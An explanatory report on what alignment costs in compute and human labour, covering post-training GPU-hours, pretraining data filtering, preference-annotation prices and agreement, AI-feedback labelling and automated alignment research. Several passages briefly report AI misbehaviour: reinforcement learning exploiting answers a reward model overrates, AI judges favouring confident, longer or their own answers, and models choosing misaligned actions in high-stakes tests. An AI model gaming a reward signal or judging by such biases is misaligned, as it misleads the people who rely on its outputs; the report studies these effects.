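| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took 1.78 million GPU-hours including development, more than the final pretraining runs of both models combined. The team spent about 12 GPU-hours on development for each GPU-hour in a final post-training run, compared with about 2 for pretraining. Counting development therefore raises post-training's share of all GPU-hours from 9% to 21%. The 12-to-1 ratio is near the bottom of Lambert's range of 10 to 100.

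It can be unclear which runs count as final. For the 32B model's SFT, Ettinger and colleagues trained with four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Morrison and colleagues count two of these runs as final because the training team merged the resulting models. The other two, which used about 18,000 GPU-hours, were presumably counted as development, although the team couldn't have known in advance which two to skip.

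The 8.34 million GPU-hours also exclude the generation of synthetic training data, which took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with slower AMD chips. The team used the results for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. GPU-hours aren't comparable across the two kinds of chip, but the estimated emissions are: 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide for generating the data, and 647 for all the final training runs, including pretraining. Someone who reuses the published data doesn't have to repeat this computation.

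Applying Olmo 3's ratios to InstructGPT gives a rough check on Leike's guess. If OpenAI's experiments had used as much compute relative to its final runs as Olmo 3's did, alignment would have taken about 7% of all the compute that went into GPT-3. That is within his 5–20% range, even without counting wages. But OpenAI's pipeline had fewer stages, and Morrison and colleagues think each stage brings its own round of experiments. In their earlier work on models with a simpler pipeline, development took only about half the compute.

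Denain and Wu of the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Morrison and colleagues, estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs used 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. This is the nearest thing to a measurement for closed developers. Olmo 3's 18% falls in that range, which suggests that the large share of compute Olmo spent on experiments is fairly normal. The estimate doesn't separate post-training from pretraining, so it gives no figure for alignment.

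### Alignment during pretraining

Some methods change the pretraining data, so they add compute to the largest training run. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first searches each document for 6,178 terms. Documents with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining set, go to a small classifier that decides whether to remove them. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

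The filter used an estimated $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.83% of the $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ used to train the model. About two thirds of the filter's compute was for a 70-billion-parameter model that labelled documents and generated data for the classifier. Training the classifier took 2%, and running it over the text took 29%. Another version reduced the filter's compute to 0.61% of training compute by using the classifier only on the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. For the rest, it removed everything the word list flagged.

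The percentage should fall as models grow, because filtering a given body of text takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model trained on it. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the overhead would be under 0.1%. However, this overhead is for filtering a single topic. O'Brien and colleagues also started from an existing collection of 24,453 relevant papers, whereas a developer filtering a less studied topic would have to pay experts to assemble one.

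The overhead looks larger in GPU-hours. The filtering took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours if all of them were reserved throughout. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 20,000 H100-hours for each training run with models of the same size and about the same amount of text, which would make the filtering about 14% of a training run. The 80 GPUs can't have been doing arithmetic for most of that time. The word search runs on ordinary processors, and O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their FLOP count because they considered its compute extremely small by comparison. A better-organized pipeline could probably bring the overhead much closer to 0.83%.

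Tice and colleagues added text to the training data, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, who removed it. They had other language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. These made up about 1% of the training text. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions from sources not used to write the documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. The effect persisted after SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents.

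Training on 1% more text takes about 1% more compute, or some 200 GPU-hours per run. Writing the documents takes additional compute. If a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest open model used, had written all 5.5 billion tokens, generation would have taken about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, compared with about $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on them. The method's total overhead is therefore closer to 2% than to 1% in FLOP, and probably higher in GPU-hours. A developer who reuses the published documents doesn't need the compute for generation.

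These percentages don't include the compute needed to revise either method. A team that wants to change the filter or the documents has to repeat the pretraining, which takes 20,000 GPU-hours even for these small models. Tice and colleagues tested a way to avoid this by training a finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half from the new documents and half repeated from earlier training. That is 0.2% of the original amount of text, or around 40 GPU-hours at the same rate per token. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. For most teams, that difference would hardly justify a new pretraining run.

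The models' average score on seven tests of general ability also fell, from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining and to 47% when they were added late. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because pretraining is expensive, so they couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

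## What does human annotation cost?

GPU-hours and FLOP don't measure the work of the people who write and judge the answers. The cost of that work is harder to estimate than the cost of a training run, partly because developers publish little about it. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Published figures often use the same term for different quantities.

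### From one judgment to a usable label

A label is an answer that an annotator writes or a judgment they make about answers, such as a demonstration for SFT or a preference comparison. Teams usually collect more labels than they use, because some turn out to be wrong, ambiguous or out of date. The minutes per label include reading the prompt and answers, checking facts and writing any explanation the instructions require. The price per label is what the buyer pays, including the annotator's wage and a vendor's margin. Agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Elapsed time is the time from ordering the labels to receiving them all.

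Most of these measures come together in the cost of a usable label:

$$\text{cost per usable label} = \frac{n \cdot m \cdot w/60 + q}{1 - d}$$

Here $n$ annotators each spend $m$ minutes on an item at an hourly price of $w$, quality control costs $q$ per item, and the team discards a share $d$ of the finished labels.

In a hypothetical project, an annotator paid \$30 an hour spends 5 minutes on each comparison, so one judgment costs \$2.50. Using three annotators per comparison raises the cost to \$7.50, and \$1 of checking brings it to \$8.50. If the team discards 20% of the labels, it has to buy 1.25 for every one it keeps, so each usable label costs \$10.63. A paper could correctly report either \$2.50 or \$10.63, but if it reports only one, it should specify whether that is the cost of a single judgment or of a usable label.

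The formula leaves out one-off costs, such as writing the instructions and screening the annotators. The team has to spread these costs over all its usable labels.

Tests, pilots and platform fees can add a lot to the cost of each label in small projects. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemizes the cost of labelling 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech on Prolific, a platform for hiring study participants, at £9 an hour. The main phase cost £162, a test and a pilot cost £72, and the platform's fee was £77.92. The total was \$416, or 8.3 cents per label, about twice the cost of the main-phase wages alone. The researchers set aside 1,200 of the comments for evaluation. Spread over the remaining 3,800, the total comes to 10.9 cents per training label.

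### What developers have collected

Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model, and to another 17,887 for the validation set, which a team uses to check a model during development. The training prompts were therefore only 65% of those ranked for the reward model. The number of SFT examples overstates the number of separate writing tasks, because the team sometimes built several training examples from one instruction by combining it with different sets of the sample questions and answers that the contractor had written.

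Meta collected far more comparisons a year later, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. In a manual check of 180 examples, the researchers had found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators', so they suggested putting more annotation effort into comparisons.

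A more recent dataset is much smaller but bases each label on several judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers that Nvidia released for anyone to use. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the answers come from 17 models. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. More than half of the pairs concern science, programming or languages other than English. For these, Nvidia required annotators to have a relevant degree, work experience as a software engineer or fluency in the language, respectively.

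The order of the three datasets depends on what one counts:

| Dataset | Items | Pairs of answers | Separate human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022), training and validation | 51,094 ranked prompts | 0.31–1.84 million | at least 51,094 rankings |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | 1.42 million | at least 1.42 million choices |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | 40,476 | about 121,000–202,000 ratings |

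The range for InstructGPT's pairs assumes that contractors ranked between four and nine answers for every prompt. Counted in pairs, InstructGPT's dataset could be larger than Llama 2's, although Meta's annotators made at least a million more choices than OpenAI's contractors made rankings. Ranking nine answers takes much longer than choosing between two, so the number of judgments isn't a reliable measure of cost either.

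Minutes per label would be a better measure, but papers seldom report them. For HelpSteer3, we can make a rough estimate from the length of the text. The average conversation and its two answers total about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, which take around four minutes to read. Annotators also rated each answer on five scales, explained each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words and justified their preference in another sentence or two. They could also search the web to check facts. Ten minutes therefore seems a low estimate for the whole task. By comparison, the hate-speech labels took about 19 seconds of paid time each.

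### Prices and contracts

Lambert's textbook puts the price of one human preference at \$1 to over \$10. At \$30 an hour, \$1 pays for two minutes of one person's time and \$10 for twenty. Llama 2's comparisons would have cost \$1.4 million to over \$14 million at these prices, but the prices were given in 2026 and are only a loose guide to what Meta paid in 2023.

Lower prices are possible. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that each human-labelled pair for their reward models cost \$0.10 to \$0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. They used their own team of fewer than 20 annotators, who could consult search engines and language models, and they took most of their pairs from public datasets. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the price would be higher for anyone who had to pay for that work.

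The Skywork team paid a low price for its labels but collected them slowly, at 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches, 14 by Lambert's count, for an average of about 100,000 a week. To get labels quickly, a developer needs a vendor that can organize a large workforce.

According to Lambert, a typical small contract with such a vendor costs about \$500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. At \$1 to \$10 each, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 preferences. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks working out the instructions and how annotators should apply them, and the buyer throws away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. The buyer hopes to see the data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week.

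If the six batches are equal in size and the team discards the first two, the price of a usable label rises by 50%, before any other losses. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model.

He also describes difficulties in buying annotation, beyond the price of the labels. Vendors have a limited supply of annotators and favour large or well-known customers. A team that wants work on mathematics or code must book it weeks ahead, and may not be able to postpone it if its model isn't ready. Some buyers had to threaten legal or financial action to get what they had ordered. Standard contract terms often forbid releasing the data, which prevents several teams from sharing the cost of one dataset. Nvidia's release of HelpSteer3 is therefore more valuable to other teams than one would expect from its size.

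### Why preference data has to be bought again

Human comparisons collected for last year's training run may not be much use this year. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers of the kind that the current model writes. Reinforcement learning then changes the model so that it writes answers unlike those the annotators compared. The reward model has little basis for scoring the new answers, and the training favours the ones it overrates. According to *Llama 2*, the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly unless it is trained on the new kind of answer, so Meta collected comparisons from the latest model before each new round of tuning.

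Annotation becomes a recurring cost when a team uses on-policy data, meaning answers from the model in training or a close relative. If a team needs 10,000 usable labels per round at \$10.63 each, one round costs about \$106,000 and six rounds cost about \$638,000. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds, with new preference annotations in each. The prompts also became more complex as the model improved, which probably increased the time needed per label.

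Old comparisons still have some value. For Llama 3, Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data it had collected, and restricted only DPO to the latest batches. For Llama 2, it mixed public comparisons of other models' answers into the reward model's training data and saw no harm. HelpSteer3 consists entirely of answers from models that its users are probably not training, yet Wang and colleagues used it to train reward models that beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two public tests. Those tests don't measure how well a reward model scores the unusual answers that appear during reinforcement learning, where stale data should do the most damage.

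Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. It would be useful to know how much accuracy a reward model loses for each round its data is out of date, because this determines how often a developer has to pay for new data. Demonstrations for SFT are less of a problem because people write the answers, which therefore don't depend on which model was current.

### Paying for agreement

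Buying several judgments of the same pair is the usual remedy for mistakes. Suppose that one answer really is better and each annotator picks it 75% of the time, independently of the others. With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.844$$

Using three annotators instead of one cuts the error rate from 25% to 15.6% and triples the price. Five would cut it to 10.4% at five times the price of one, so each two added annotators help less than the previous two. Asking two people, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same result as always asking three. Two annotators who each have a 25% error rate disagree 37.5% of the time, so this method takes an average of 2.375 judgments per pair and costs 21% less. Spending the same money on new pairs might do more good, depending on how much each additional label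 improves the model.

Measured agreement between annotators is mostly 70% to 80%. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. On 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also declare a tie, agreement was close to 80%. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement would imply that each annotator was right about 84% of the time.

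Annotators who share a bias agree more often without being more accurate. Suppose three annotators compare pairs of answers, and in a quarter of the pairs the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident. If all three prefer the worse answer in those pairs and judge the rest correctly, they will agree on every pair, but the majority will be right only 75% of the time. Using three annotators instead of one would then triple the cost without improving accuracy. Agreement rates on different tasks or scales also aren't comparable, because the rate expected by chance changes with the number of options.

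Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common options, $p_e$ is 50%, so 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.45. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but they use a weighted kappa, which counts "slightly better" against "better" as a minor disagreement, and they calculated it after cleaning the data. For each pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. They also removed any pair for which one annotator had called both answers invalid.

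This cleaning may well improve a reward model, but the 0.890 figure applies only to the labels Nvidia kept. It doesn't show how consistent the annotators were on the whole set, or how many judgments Nvidia paid for. The cleaning probably also removes many of the difficult cases, where guidance would help a model most. A team that copied the procedure would need to budget for both the discarded ratings and the discarded pairs.

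Comparing two similar answers yields less information for the money, since the annotator still has to read both. *Llama 2* reports that people agreed less on such pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. As models improve, a larger share of pairs will presumably be similar.

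Comparing annotators' labels with carefully verified ones gives a better idea of accuracy than measuring how often annotators agree with each other. Liu and colleagues had people relabel pairs without help from language models, and the new labels matched the team's verified ones on 81% of pairs where the preference was fairly objective and 76% of the more subjective pairs. The verified labels are also human judgments, but the people who made them had used search engines and run code where it helped.

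Accuracy may be the wrong measure for subjective questions. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, asks whether disagreement is noise or signal, which determines whether it makes sense to pay to remove it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that OpenAI used InstructGPT's contractors as an extension of its own researchers, since it selected them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. On that view, a contractor who disagrees is making a mistake. But if the aim is to find out what users in general want, the disagreement is information, and a team that filters it out pays to lose that information.

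Contractors who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same vendors who hadn't taken it. The test may still have been worth the money, because it was also meant to find people who could recognize sensitive content.

Some labels may not express any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent annotators also erred in a particular direction. Removing those annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More votes from the same kind of annotator would not have fixed this, because a majority vote cancels only errors that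 point in different directions. Finding the inconsistent annotators would require repeating questions, which adds to the cost of annotation.

### Instructions, training and working conditions

Annotators can only be as consistent as their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues kept revising theirs as they found confusing or contradictory passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. At first they asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labels from before and after such a change don't measure the same thing, so revising the instructions can make earlier labels unusable even if the model hasn't changed.

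HelpSteer3's guidelines run to several pages and list eleven reasons to skip a task, such as private information or a question about events after July 2024. An annotator has to read at least part of a task before skipping it. If the vendor pays for that time, each completed label costs more.

The training cost per label depends on how many labels each annotator produces. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3, so each contributed about 19 to 32 ratings on average, not counting work on pairs that Nvidia later removed. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors averaged nearly 1,300 rankings each for the reward model. If an hour of training costs \$30 per person, it adds between \$0.90 and \$1.60 to each HelpSteer3 rating but only about two cents to each InstructGPT ranking. A large workforce finishes sooner and brings in more points of view, but the buyer or the vendor has to train far more people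 for the same number of labels.

The vendor can also affect the labels. Annotators from Scale AI, who did most of the work on HelpSteer3, tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. *Llama 2* also mentions that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. A team that chooses its vendor by price alone therefore risks getting labels that produce a worse model.

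Much of the public information about pay comes from the companies that buy or sell the work. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI based pay on the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living, while Translated paid at least the local minimum wage. Neither description includes an hourly rate. The annotators' locations suggest that rates varied a good deal. The United States had 57% of the annotators for the general prompts but 25% of those for programming, and India and Egypt together had another 35% of the programming annotators. Expert labels may therefore cost less than the required qualifications would suggest.

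Some papers give an hourly figure. The hate-speech study paid £9 an hour, which Prolific classes as a good rate, and the platform's fee added a third to that. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) cites a rate of \$25 an hour for an earlier dataset, for which annotators from a professional vendor marked unsupported passages in model answers. It estimates the total at about \$3,000, or 120 hours. OpenAI anonymously surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, and of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed. This is weak evidence, because more than half of the team didn't reply and people who depend on a client for work have a reason to be polite.

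Safety labeling also exposes annotators to harmful text. *Llama 2* reports that both answers were unsafe in 35% of Meta's safety comparisons and one was unsafe in another 18%. Annotators therefore read at least one unsafe answer in more than half of the comparisons, often after writing a prompt designed to provoke it. Nvidia avoided most of this exposure by removing unsafe prompts and answers from HelpSteer3 before annotation and telling annotators to skip any that remained. As a result, the dataset contains little that could teach a model when to refuse, and developers who need such examples have to get them elsewhere.

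The price per label reflects the burden of safety labelling on annotators only if the buyer pays for shorter shifts, counselling or higher wages. Otherwise the annotators bear that burden themselves, and the price understates it.

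## How much human work can AI feedback replace, and at what price?

Published estimates of the price of AI feedback range from a tenth to less than a hundredth of the price of human labels. In a small project, the remaining human work can cost more than the AI labels.

### How a model compares two answers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) prompt a model with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. The resulting label might be 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second.

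The order in which an AI judge sees two answers affects which one it prefers. Lee and colleagues tested three of Google's PaLM 2 models as judges by showing them pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked whichever summary was in the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the cost of a label.

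Larger judges also agreed with human labels more often, from 62.7% for the smallest model to 78.0% for the largest. Extra compute doesn't always help, since averaging over 16 sampled explanations instead of using one lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Lee and colleagues compare their 78% with the 73–77% agreement among human annotators on the same dataset, but this comparison favors the model because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident.

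Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, steers the judge with a written list of principles. The judge receives a principle from the list, for example one about encouraging violence, and picks the answer that fits it better. The model also uses the list to criticize and revise its own answers, and the revised answers become SFT examples, so the method replaces some human writing as well as human judgment.

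A rubric is more specific, with criteria for a single prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has strict rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and looser principles, such as using engaging language. Developers usually have a model write the rubrics too, but writing one for every training prompt adds noticeably to the cost of preparing the data.

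### The price of a label

The price comparison in Lee and colleagues dates from September 2023. Their average prompt for comparing two summaries was 830 tokens long, and the model's explanation took 61. GPT-4 then cost \$0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and \$0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. With both orders, one label costs

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) = 0.057$$

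dollars, or about \$0.06. For the human price, they used Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about \$0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries came to 304 words on average, so a human label would cost $304/50 \times 0.11$, or \$0.67.

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. They note that the estimate omits the cost of training annotators, the difference in price between experts and crowd workers, and the cost of setting up the AI labelling. Both prices are also hypothetical, since the judge was PaLM 2 and the human labels came from existing datasets. The estimate includes the prompt only once for each order of the two responses, although the model processes it twice, first to write the explanation and then to give the verdict. Including the full price of both passes would raise the AI price to about \$0.11 per label,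 making it only six times cheaper than the human label.

*HRLAIF*, a Tencent paper by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), reports a far wider gap. Labelling nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and "approximately ¥150" with human annotators, a ratio of about 470. The unit is nominally the same, but nine answers make 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at the stated human price of ¥6.3 per pair. The ¥150 would pay for only about 24 pairs.

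The human price also covers three people's judgments of each pair, while the AI price covers only one model's. With a single annotator at ¥2.1 per pair, the human cost would be about ¥76 per prompt. The AI labels were about 240, 470 or 710 times cheaper, depending on the human figure used.

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a label from AI feedback costs less than \$0.01, while a human preference costs \$1 to over \$10. His example judge is GPT-4o, now an old model, and a newer one that reasons at length before each verdict could cost more. In a recent hate-speech study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for \$28, or about \$0.001 each, though these were short comments rather than pairs of answers.

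| Source | Judge | AI price | Human price | Human price relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 prices | GPT-4 | \$0.06 per pair | \$0.67 per pair | 12 times |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | ¥0.009 per pair | ¥6.3 per pair, three annotators | 710 times |
| Lambert, 2026 prices | GPT-4o | under \$0.01 | \$1 to over \$10 | over 100 times |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | GPT-5.2 | \$0.001 per comment | \$0.083 per comment | 77 times |

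These prices exclude the cost of building the judge model. Even so, AI labels make it much cheaper to keep preference data up to date. In the earlier example, six rounds of 10,000 comparisons cost about \$638,000 with human labels. At Lambert's AI price, they would cost at most \$600.

### How good are the resulting models?

Lee and colleagues trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels for the same tasks. For summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback model to the SFT model 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model to the SFT model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the SFT model.

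Some of the improvement over the SFT model came from longer answers. After a correction for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 59% and 61%, so the two kinds of feedback were still about equal. The judge was also much larger than the model being trained, so its labels passed on some of its greater ability. But when Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size, people still preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 68% of the time.

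AI labels did worse on questions with a right answer. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's labels matched human ones on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct. After a model was trained on these labels, it won more preference comparisons, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

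To fix this, they gave the judge reference answers to check against. Agreement rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple-choice questions, while the price per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Training on these labels and some additional safety data left satisfaction 2.08 points above its level before reinforcement learning. The test set had only 240 prompts, so the earlier fall was 11 answers and the rise was 5, and chance could account for a good part of either. Newer judges are much better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, but the same problem can arise wherever the judge can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one.

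Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Buying more labels doesn't correct an AI judge that overrates a certain kind of answer, just as it doesn't correct a bias that human annotators share. Models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

The hate-speech study found a bias of this kind. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 flagged hostility towards immigrants 49 percentage points more often than people did, and the open model Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Better instructions removed similar gaps on several other topics but not on this one.

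### Sending only the hard cases to people

Lambert reads the later research as favouring a mixture of human and AI labels, at least on broad tests that include reasoning. In this mixture, people label the difficult items and a model labels the rest. The main problem is finding the difficult items without paying people to look at every item.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which pairs of answers people should label. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train the reward model on those labels. They then subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A large positive difference suggests an easy pair that GPT-4o labelled correctly. A strongly negative difference suggests a mistake, so the method reverses the label without human review. People label pairs near the edge of this negative region, where the right answer is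 less obvious.

The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset.

People had to label 6% of the pairs in a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and 7% of the pairs in a dataset of summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained models on the different sets of labels with DPO, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each model with the SFT model.

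| Labels | Human share | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with random pairs labelled by people | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs clearly mattered, since the same number of human labels on random pairs achieved much less. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it filtered out noisy labels. If so, a team that had paid for all the human labels could probably have improved its results by filtering them too.

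The money saved depends on how much the difficult pairs cost to label. Suppose a team needs labels for 100,000 pairs, at \$1 for a human label and \$0.01 for an AI label. Labelling everything by hand would cost \$100,000, while AI labels for all pairs and human labels for the difficult 6% would cost \$7,000. But difficult pairs take longer and may need experts. If they cost three times as much as the average pair, the total would be \$19,000, and the saving would fall from 93% to 81%.

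The 6–7% also excludes the human-labelled test set, which a team would need to choose the method's settings. These settings matter a lot. In one experiment on the dialogue data, the reward model reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds, but only 75.8% when Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor filtered the AI ones.

Xu and colleagues' reward models were surprisingly accurate. Those behind the main results predicted human preferences on 89.6% of dialogue pairs and 88.0% of summary pairs, and models trained on the fully relabelled datasets did slightly better. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on all their human labels from similar collections and reached only 72–79%. A stronger base model might explain part of the gap, but people agree with each other only 73–77% of the time on summaries, so Xu and colleagues' data was presumably cleaner or easier. Their method may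 save less where annotators often disagree.

The share of items that go to people could also shrink over time. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026), people label only the lyrics that the models are unsure about. Fine-tuning one of the models on 100 of the resulting labels cut the number of lyrics sent to people by 15.4%. This was a small pilot on a very different task, and sending fewer items to people saves money only if the model has become more accurate, not just more confident.

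Training on AI labels can make classifiers overconfident. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, classifiers trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11–30% of their mistakes, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A system that sends only low-confidence items to people would miss more of these mistakes.

### Where the human work goes

Some of the human work moves to writing the criteria. In the hate-speech study, annotators agreed poorly when they had to answer one broad question, so the researchers split it into whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. They then gave the models the annotators' guidelines, word for word, as the prompt. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of GPT-5.2's labels did better with the two questions than with one. The study leaves design costs out of its comparison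 because they were about the same for people and models, so the AI labels saved nothing here.

People also have to check the AI judge. Li and colleagues had evaluators check 500 pairs in each main prompt category, or 2,000 pairs if the four categories they report are the only ones. At ¥6.3 per pair, that would cost ¥12,600, about twice the roughly ¥5,900 for labelling all 18,500 training prompts with the basic AI method. The total is still tiny compared with the millions of yuan that human labels for the whole set would have cost.

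In smaller projects, evaluation can use up most of the saving from AI labels. The hate-speech study reports that AI labels cost a tenth as much as human labels and produced better classifiers in three of four cases. But it tested all the classifiers on 1,200 comments, each labelled by several people. Judging by the annotators' paid time, labelling these comments accounted for roughly \$250 of the \$416 spent on human labels. A team that used GPT-5.2 for the training labels would still need this test set, and would spend about \$285 in all, including \$6 for filtering the comments. That saves around 30%. A project ten times larger would save a higher percentage, because the test set would cost no more.

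Some of the work that AI feedback leaves to humans requires more expertise than the work it replaces. Xu and colleagues consider companies whose customers can't share their data, so the customers' own specialists would have to write the principles, label the difficult pairs and check a small sample of the easy ones, under 0.1% of the data, to make sure that the AI judge is doing the task correctly. Lee and colleagues think that trained experts should remain the standard for preference labels in medicine, law and employment.

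### Automating the research

Developing alignment methods also takes a lot of researchers' time, and AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

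A separate program scored the results on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability. The agents weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or on text from a stronger model. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

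28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. Giving agents a human proposal as a starting point didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly \$4 per hour and a human researcher \$150. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours costs \$960, less than the \$1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The \$4 covers only the use of the language model. Training the roughly 150 methods per problem also took about 75 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation.

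The paper cautions against treating the result as a direct comparison between agents and people. The human researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it is probably too high. For three of the seven problems, no human proposal both improved the benchmarks and preserved general ability, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours on average.

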